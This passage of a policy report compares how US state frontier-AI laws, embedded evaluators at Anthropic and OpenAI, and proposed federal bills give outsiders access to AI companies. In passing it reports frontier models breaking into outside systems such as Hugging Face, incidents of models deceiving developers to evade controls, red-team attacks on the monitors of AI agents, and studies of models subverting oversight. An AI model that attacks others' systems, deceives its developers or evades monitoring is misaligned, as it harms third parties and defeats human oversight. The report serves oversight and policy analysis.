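Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Officials who ask for access are entitled only to a version "with redactions", whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general read unredacted reports. However, the Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted report that officials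 hold from freedom of information requests, so it seems to have expected them to obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit.

The penalties leave a similar gap. The attorney general can sue a developer that has no audit done, but the Act does not list hindering an auditor or destroying records the developer should have kept as separate violations. The state would have to argue that an audit without proper access did not meet the law's audit requirement.

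Illinois also requires large developers to file an annual disclosure statement, which names their owners and contacts, before they develop or operate a frontier model there. This resembles registration with the Care Quality Commission, but the Illinois agency has no express power to refuse or cancel a filing because a company is unsafe. A developer that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

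| Question | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published | Framework and transparency reports | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report |
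| Sent to the state in confidence | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Same | Same |
| Kept | Unredacted originals, five years | Same | Same; full audit report for deployment plus five years |
| Official may demand unredacted documents | No express power | No express power | No; audit report only with redactions |
| Official may interview staff, test a model or enter an office | No | No | No |
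| Outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| What the auditor may see | Not applicable | Not applicable | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that most of these duties cover, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's 3% penalty would be $15 million. The American penalty would have little financial effect on the largest developers, though they might want to avoid the publicity.

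### Whistleblowers as a source of information

Officials cannot enter and inspect AI companies under these laws, so enforcement relies partly on reports from employees. SB 53 and the Illinois Act forbid developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. California also lets whistleblowers who win in court recover their lawyers' fees. New York's Act has no comparable section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report public dangers.

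A whistleblower can be more useful than an inspection visit, because staff may know about records, such as a test database, that an inspector would not know to ask for. Brookings, a think tank, praises SB 53's whistleblower protections and internal reporting channels as a way to surface early warnings. Large developers must let staff report concerns internally and anonymously. Illinois also requires developers to update the person who made the report every month on what they have done about it. They must share such reports with officers and directors each quarter, except any officer or director whom the report accuses, so directors would find it difficult to claim they had not been told.

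But the protection is narrow. In Illinois, a "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This should include a safety lead, but may not include a salesperson who hears that managers have cancelled a test, and it does not clearly include contractors. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, unless the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act. Someone worried about a rushed release would have to judge whether it met either standard before knowing whether the law protected them.

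Employees who suffer retaliation in Illinois would also have to look elsewhere for a remedy. The Act does not list retaliation among the violations it penalises and gives nobody a private right to sue, though it leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act in place. The clause that exempts employees' reports from freedom of information requests also appears to contain a drafting mistake, because it refers to section 30, which has nothing to do with whistleblowers, instead of section 20.

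Even perfect whistleblower protection would not let a state agency choose whom to interview, as a hospital inspector can. The agency hears from people who are angry or brave enough to contact it, not from the contented majority who might explain why a complaint was wrong. If the agency then wants to check the complaint, none of the three laws expressly gives it the power to obtain the documents.

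### Evidence after an incident

An Illinois incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. This is enough to alert an agency but not enough for it to investigate. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep.

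The omission matters more for AI than for many other industries. To find out why an agent attacked another company's computers, an investigator would want the agent's logs, instructions and permissions, and the exact version of the model. Developers update models often and may delete logs to save space or protect users' privacy. Five years of unredacted frameworks would not replace these records. SB 1047's duty to record tests in enough detail to repeat them would have preserved some of this material, and the British nuclear inspectors' power to order that things be left undisturbed would cover most of it.

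An incident must also qualify before anyone has to report it. The laws define critical safety incidents as:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk.

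OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but no injuries were reported, so the break-in would probably count as a reportable incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI and made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI could dispute that. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents of similar misbehaviour by frontier developers' products, few of which would meet the definition. The threshold would spare agencies many trivial reports, but it would also exclude many near misses from which they could learn.

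Europe has had related problems. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty about what the EU's reporting duty covers.

Other law fills part of the gap. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can punish it for destroying any. According to Park, 15 Republican attorneys general formally told OpenAI to keep its evidence after the Hugging Face break-in, in preparation for possible litigation. The named states did not include California, New York or Illinois. Officials can send such a demand only after they hear of an incident, and routine deletion may have begun by then.

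### Whether the state can verify

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written a year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examine how California should implement the law. They describe it as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify the companies' claims. They value the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

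*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues more bluntly that the law has no systematic means of checking compliance, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute's wording mostly supports this view. An agency that receives summaries can compare them with each other and with news reports, but not with the company's files. Carnegie's call for better assessment also suggests that California cannot yet verify what it receives.

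One of the Carnegie report's writers now works for the California Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, while an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. These connections give the report practical knowledge, but they are also a reason to read its more favourable judgements of the law with some care.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good objection to a law that lists the tests every developer must run, since many of those tests might be useless in a year. It is a weaker objection to inspection powers like those of bank examiners, which do not prescribe how a company should work.

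The federal government could also change what the states check. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes a growing consensus among lawmakers on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. All three laws let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In Illinois, a federal standard qualifies only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, though Congress could still override the state law directly.

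### Enforcement so far

Only SB 53 was in force in 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. The dispute was partly about what the framework meant, and the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release, according to Fortune (2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the possible violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 sets such a low standard.

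The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and California does not appear to have announced a penalty since. An outsider found the alleged breach by comparing two public documents, so publication lets people check some promises. They can do this only when a promise is precise enough for a breach to be clear and the company's own publications reveal the failure.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more visibly active under other laws. In Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), he described a new AI accountability programme and his investigation of sexual images that Grok generated without people's consent. Newsom now wants stronger powers than the law he signed provides. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November he proposed mandatory outside oversight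 and an emergency power to shut down AI systems.

### The release-decision case

Suppose the developer whose managers cut the tests short is a large company in San Francisco. Whether it violated SB 53 would depend largely on what it had written in its framework. If it had promised to finish certain tests before any release, stopping them early would be a violation. If it had promised only "appropriate testing", it could argue that the tests it ran were enough.

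The Office of Emergency Services could read the transparency report but could not use SB 53 to demand the messages or the test records. The attorney general would need to use a general subpoena or sue to get them. The company could leave the unfinished tests out of its summary, but it would risk a penalty if the omission made the report materially misleading.

The safety lead could report to the attorney general, and SB 53 would probably protect the disclosure because the lead's job includes assessing such risks. The engineer might also be protected. Neither would have to report anything, and the executive who approved the release would have little reason to. Officials would have no right to run the missing tests.

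New York's office would start with much the same information. Its rules might eventually require companies to report abandoned tests, which would be a modest but useful change.

In Illinois from 2028, an auditor could ask for the test records, and for the messages if they helped explain why the company departed from its framework. The auditor might have to read them in a company office without taking notes, and could not compel the three employees to talk or run the tests. The attorney general would then receive a redacted report and could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Because the audit is annual, this might happen many months after the release, and the Act gives no official the power to withdraw the model in the meantime.

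## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, September to December 2026

The American state laws give no official the power to enter a frontier developer's offices, but two companies have invited a few private evaluators in. METR began working inside Anthropic in August 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. All of the evaluators' access depends on the company's consent, but they can talk to staff and read internal data as well as test models, so they see more of a company than the government institutes usually do.

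### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first pledge on 12 September, after a summer in which several developers' models had attacked outside systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow the pace at which they improve their models. As a first step, he wanted each company to grant "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. He considered this access the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has done so.

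Amodei committed Anthropic immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. They sit among the staff in much the same way, but a bank cannot make them leave.

Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but Amodei called it "ongoing". A company can end a unilateral commitment without anyone else's agreement.

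Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would do likewise, according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the government and AI companies, followed on 29 September. Anthropic, which signed it, summarises the relevant pledge as a commitment to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". This commits a developer to much less than giving evaluators employee-like access, and hiring a firm to test a model remotely would arguably satisfy it.

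### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the evaluators can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

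Anthropic gave up any right to veto what METR publishes under this arrangement. It can still redact narrow categories of information fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms follow about a year of gradually deeper access. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A METR employee later spent three weeks, ending in March 2026, attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

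Two months later, METR (2026) published an unfavourable review of another Anthropic risk report, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic still gave METR access that August. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access, although a company that advertises its openness would be embarrassed to exclude one of the best-known evaluators.

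Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, which means they can't hold shares in the company they assess. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that access is not enough without expert evaluators and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

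Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable arrangements by early December, so the evaluators are working at the two companies whose leaders volunteered first.

### What METR did at Anthropic

The best evidence of what access by consent can produce is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems in each model.

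METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and how much employees used AI. METR's own list of materials, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from different stages of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

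Fifteen interviews are enough to ask the people who produced the figures what the figures mean. METR was not trying to judge how a whole company treats staff who object to a release, which would take more interviews.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models, and used most of them for data analysis. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that METR can afford to refuse fees because it lives on donations. In August METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access to the company.

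One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict. The legal limits on where senior bank examiners may work next do not apply to METR's staff.

### What METR found

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

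The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

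METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Inside access affected this estimate. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Data on unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

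METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

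Anthropic's public statement left readers with a different impression from the private one, though it was not false. Testing a model could not have revealed this difference. An inspector with the power to demand documents would look for the same kind of difference between a company's public and internal accounts.

METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic has no legal duty to change anything when an evaluator disagrees with it about a threshold.

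### What Anthropic removed

For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which went beyond the narrow categories it had announced in October. The most likely explanation is that the work began under older terms, two months before the announcement, but the difference matters to anyone who reads the assessment as a test of the new arrangement.

METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks that might slow the research.

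Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if rapid automated research is dangerous, publishing how one company achieved it could make the danger worse. But the information is also commercially valuable, and a reader cannot tell which concern led to any particular redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

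METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing them. METR thought the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

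The redacted evidence would not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain. Other experts might have interpreted the same figures differently, but the redactions prevent them from examining those figures.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in order to get a report at all. He also endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full version. A regulator could read the whole report without publishing it, as the Financial Conduct Authority does with its skilled person reviews.

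Anthropic also changed what METR was allowed to investigate. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR knew what the redactions hid from the public, but it did not find out how the computing power was divided. That information would have helped in judging whether Anthropic was putting more effort into safety, as Amodei had promised in September.

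### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. OpenAI decides what to open for each project, whereas evaluators at Anthropic start with roughly the access an internal team has.

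Apollo Research has the longest of the pilots with a published length. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access". They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. The work covers four questions:

- whether training rewards subversion;
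- whether demanding tests can provoke it;
- whether it has happened while OpenAI used models internally;
- whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected public and unreleased models, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and researchers who can explain them. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affect what they can judge for themselves.

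METR's first project at OpenAI examines misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week exercise, and METR and OpenAI have since preliminarily agreed on another test of it.

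Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail on terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' step-by-step reasoning. They can also read transcripts from earlier training runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe.

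OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the evaluation, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

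An especially strong restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. At Anthropic, data on unreleased models made the acceleration hard to deny, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. Under Transluce's terms, the public could not read an equivalent finding until OpenAI released the model.

Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than leaving them with the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, because the committee can halt a release under the terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's parent organisation, so it is not a substitute for a regulator.

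Researchers from Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, though they will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it should not count for much as outside scrutiny.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo cannot freely publish what OpenAI's employees tell it. It may use that information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

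The rule sensibly guards against casual remarks becoming headlines, since engineers speculate, misremember and talk about projects they know only slightly. Attestation also makes the company responsible for the statement, so OpenAI could not blame a junior employee if it later proved false.

The rule works worst for complaints about managers. Apollo can check an engineer's claim about a model by running an experiment, but it may be unable to check a claim that an executive told staff to stop a test unless it can see the messages. A company would be most reluctant to attest to such a claim if it was true and damaging. Apollo could report that the company refused, but readers would not know what the employee had said.

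Employees also take a risk when they talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR, which led to a dispute. A company has good reason to object when staff share secrets outside the agreed channels, because other companies will not admit evaluators who might receive them. An employee could reply that it is proper to report a problem to an organisation invited in to look for problems. A clear written rule on what staff may share would protect both sides better than leaving employees to guess.

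The law gives these employees little protection. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, but a nonprofit evaluator such as METR is not a government authority. An OpenAI safety researcher would therefore have stronger legal protection for reporting a concern to the attorney general than for describing it to METR.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

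Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's agreements do not meet Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce supports his argument by calling its own access "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI presented the pilots as honouring the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may satisfy the Accord, but he takes the omission as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

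On 29 September Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions. Less than seven weeks later, Apollo accepted scoped access at OpenAI. That may have been reasonable, since six people with limited access will learn more than none, but it shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has, because Apollo could refuse OpenAI's terms only by giving up the chance to do the work.

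In OpenAI's favour, Mowshowitz points out that it was not forced to do any of this. It chose credible evaluators and gave them important questions. It also let them publish the limits on their access, which is partly why outsiders know about those limits. After this first phase, Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

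The critics are right about the wording of the promises. Access to selected resources for selected projects may prove useful, but it is not employee-level access. The pilots will look like a cautious start if the fuller assessments happen in 2027. Otherwise, OpenAI will have broken a public pledge that no official will have the power to enforce.

### Permission compared with legal powers

In some ways the evaluators get more access than an inspector would. METR saw forecasts for a model that did not yet exist, and few statutes would let an official ask for such forecasts without a specific reason. The evaluators also have the technical skill to understand what they find, which the Care Quality Commission sometimes lacked even in hospitals.

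They are weaker wherever their interests conflict with the company's. The table compares the two arrangements with the powers of the older inspectorates.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI | Inspectors with legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the scope? | Anthropic and METR; Anthropic dropped one planned check | OpenAI agrees each project and decides on further requests | The inspectorate, within its statute |
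| Must staff answer? | No, but Anthropic encourages them to talk | No | Yes for British nuclear inspectors; no express duty under the CQC's powers |
| Are staff who talk protected? | No specific protection announced | No specific protection announced | Obstructing a witness is a crime under British nuclear law |
| Who can publish? | METR, with redactions but no veto under the October terms | The evaluators, with redactions; Transluce cannot cover internal-only models | The CQC must publish its reports; bank examinations are normally confidential |
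| When does access end? | Described as ongoing | After six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo | When the legislature changes the law |
| What does refusal cost? | Criticism | Criticism | Fines, prosecution or loss of a licence, depending on the regime |

Legal powers have the least clear advantage in publication. METR told the public more about Anthropic than bank examiners told Silicon Valley Bank's depositors before the bank failed. But the examiners could see the full evidence and had the authority to act on it. The outside evaluators at Anthropic could not act on the evidence they saw, and it was not available to the officials and legislators who might have acted.

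During a four-month pilot with an agreed end date, a company can put off a controversial decision until the evaluators have gone. It can also choose not to invite them back. The operator of a nuclear plant cannot wait for its resident inspectors to leave, because the regulator replaces them.

Amodei does not regard a company's permission as sufficient. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI.

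### The release-decision case

Suppose METR had been working inside the developer on Anthropic's October terms when managers cut the tests short. Like a resident nuclear inspector, it might have noticed the tests stopping. It could have read the test records and any messages in the systems the company's risk team used, but perhaps not a private exchange between the executives. The safety lead, the engineer and the executive could have talked to METR if they chose to, and the company would have encouraged them in general terms to do so. METR could probably have run the missing tests on the model.

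If METR concluded that the company had broken its own rules, the company could not block publication. It could remove details that fell within the agreed categories, such as messages to a lawyer. It could also try to take the release decision out of the assessment's scope, as Anthropic did with the check on computing power, but METR could disclose that too.

The evaluators would learn less on OpenAI's terms. Apollo's four questions are about how models behave, so they would mostly not cover a dispute between managers and a safety lead. Transluce might find in the safety documents a reference to an unfinished test and ask for the rest of the records, but OpenAI would decide whether to supply them. If the safety lead told Apollo that managers had ignored the objection, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI attested to it or other evidence proved it.

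Under either arrangement, a company that refused to cooperate would risk bad publicity, but the agreements are not known to provide any other penalty. Under Transluce's terms, the unredacted findings would also go to a board committee with the power to halt a release. But a six-week assessment might finish after the model's release, and the committee would then have to decide whether to withdraw a product that was earning money.

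## Proposals to make access compulsory

Anthropic and OpenAI could stop admitting evaluators without breaking any statute. Legislators, campaigners and Anthropic have proposed laws that would require AI companies to give outsiders access. These proposals go further than Illinois's annual audits, but none had become law by early December 2026. They differ most on who would inspect the companies. Some would send government staff, while others would rely on private assessors, whom the developer might hire.

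### Testing by the US Energy Department

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing the most advanced AI systems. Some of the testing would be classified, according to the bill's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

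Developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, potentially including code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. They could not deploy a covered system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. At that rate, a developer that refused to comply for a year would owe at least $365 million. Most inspection laws instead set a maximum fine, which a court can reduce.

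The bill would give very deep access to models but much less to organisations. A developer could argue that staff messages about a release are not needed to test a model, and officials would have no right to enter an office or interview anyone. The government would choose the testers and pay for them.

One objection is that model weights held by the government might leak. The Energy Department is a sensible choice to hold them because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and is used to guarding secrets. Even so, testing on the developers' own machines would usually be safer.

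The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter records no action since.

### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic published a legislative proposal, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, summarised in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic had previously supported laws that required only transparency. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. He now considered the risks clear enough for binding regulation, and cited the cybersecurity dangers of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

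He took the US Federal Aviation Administration as his model. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research that could accelerate the other three.

If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the release or reverse it. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei does not settle who would pay.

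Compulsory third-party testing before release would make it matter less whether the company had finished its own tests. But Amodei's summary mentions auditing only briefly and does not mention staff interviews or a right of entry. An inspector with only the powers it describes might therefore learn that a model was dangerous without learning that the company's managers had ignored a warning about it.

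Anthropic has an interest in the outcome and has promised the proposal "substantial financial backing". It already lets outsiders test its models, so a legal duty would probably cost it less than it would cost competitors that don't. A computing threshold would spare small start-ups at first, but one that grew large enough to challenge Anthropic would have to pay for testing too. But the proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own products, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in 2026. The safeguards Amodei wants against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions would protect Anthropic, but any developer subject to such a power would need them. Legislators could reasonably adopt the idea while setting the thresholds and choosing the testers without Anthropic's help.

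### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in the same month. It would have required large developers to undergo audits by organisations licensed by CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a fuller bill with five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

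The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up two levels of outside scrutiny. A "large" developer is one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million in revenue. It would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor would be entitled to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" reasonably necessary for the work. The Illinois law, which shares much of the wording of the bill's audit section, mentions only materials.

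A developer counts as "very large" if it has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period. Such a developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The assessor would judge whether the developer's framework was good enough, as well as whether the developer had followed it. This would close the main gap in the Illinois audit, which a developer can pass by promising very little. The assessor would also examine the developer's governance and internal use of models, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by keeping its riskiest model in-house.

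At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. Officials could demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, and order an extra assessment after a serious incident. The public would get a redacted version, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that looked too broad.

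A very large developer that refused an assessor access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The penalty clause does not cover the duties to keep records for five years and to show officials the unredacted report. The Attorney General could seek a court injunction to enforce these duties, but an order to keep records would have little effect on a developer that had already destroyed them.

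The bill also requires the developer to make its personnel available, but no employee has a personal duty to answer questions, and the bill does not protect employees from retaliation for what they tell an assessor. Access to "systems" presumably includes testing the models. A developer might dispute this, because elsewhere the bill expressly mentions access to "an AI model, model weights, training data, source code". Naming the model in the access clause too would prevent that dispute.

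Developers could impose security rules on both annual auditors and licensed assessors. An auditor might have to read documents on the company's premises without taking notes, as in Illinois. Rules for assessors must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the assessor must report any material limit on access. The approach for assessors is a better answer to the objection about secrets, because it protects the information without letting the company make the work impractical.

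An unfavourable assessment would not by itself stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to the recommendations, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The bill sets no specific penalty for an inadequate response, though officials might add requirements by regulation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

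These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from improvised bans, and they would be entitled to a hearing and to see the evidence against them.

### Who could do the assessing

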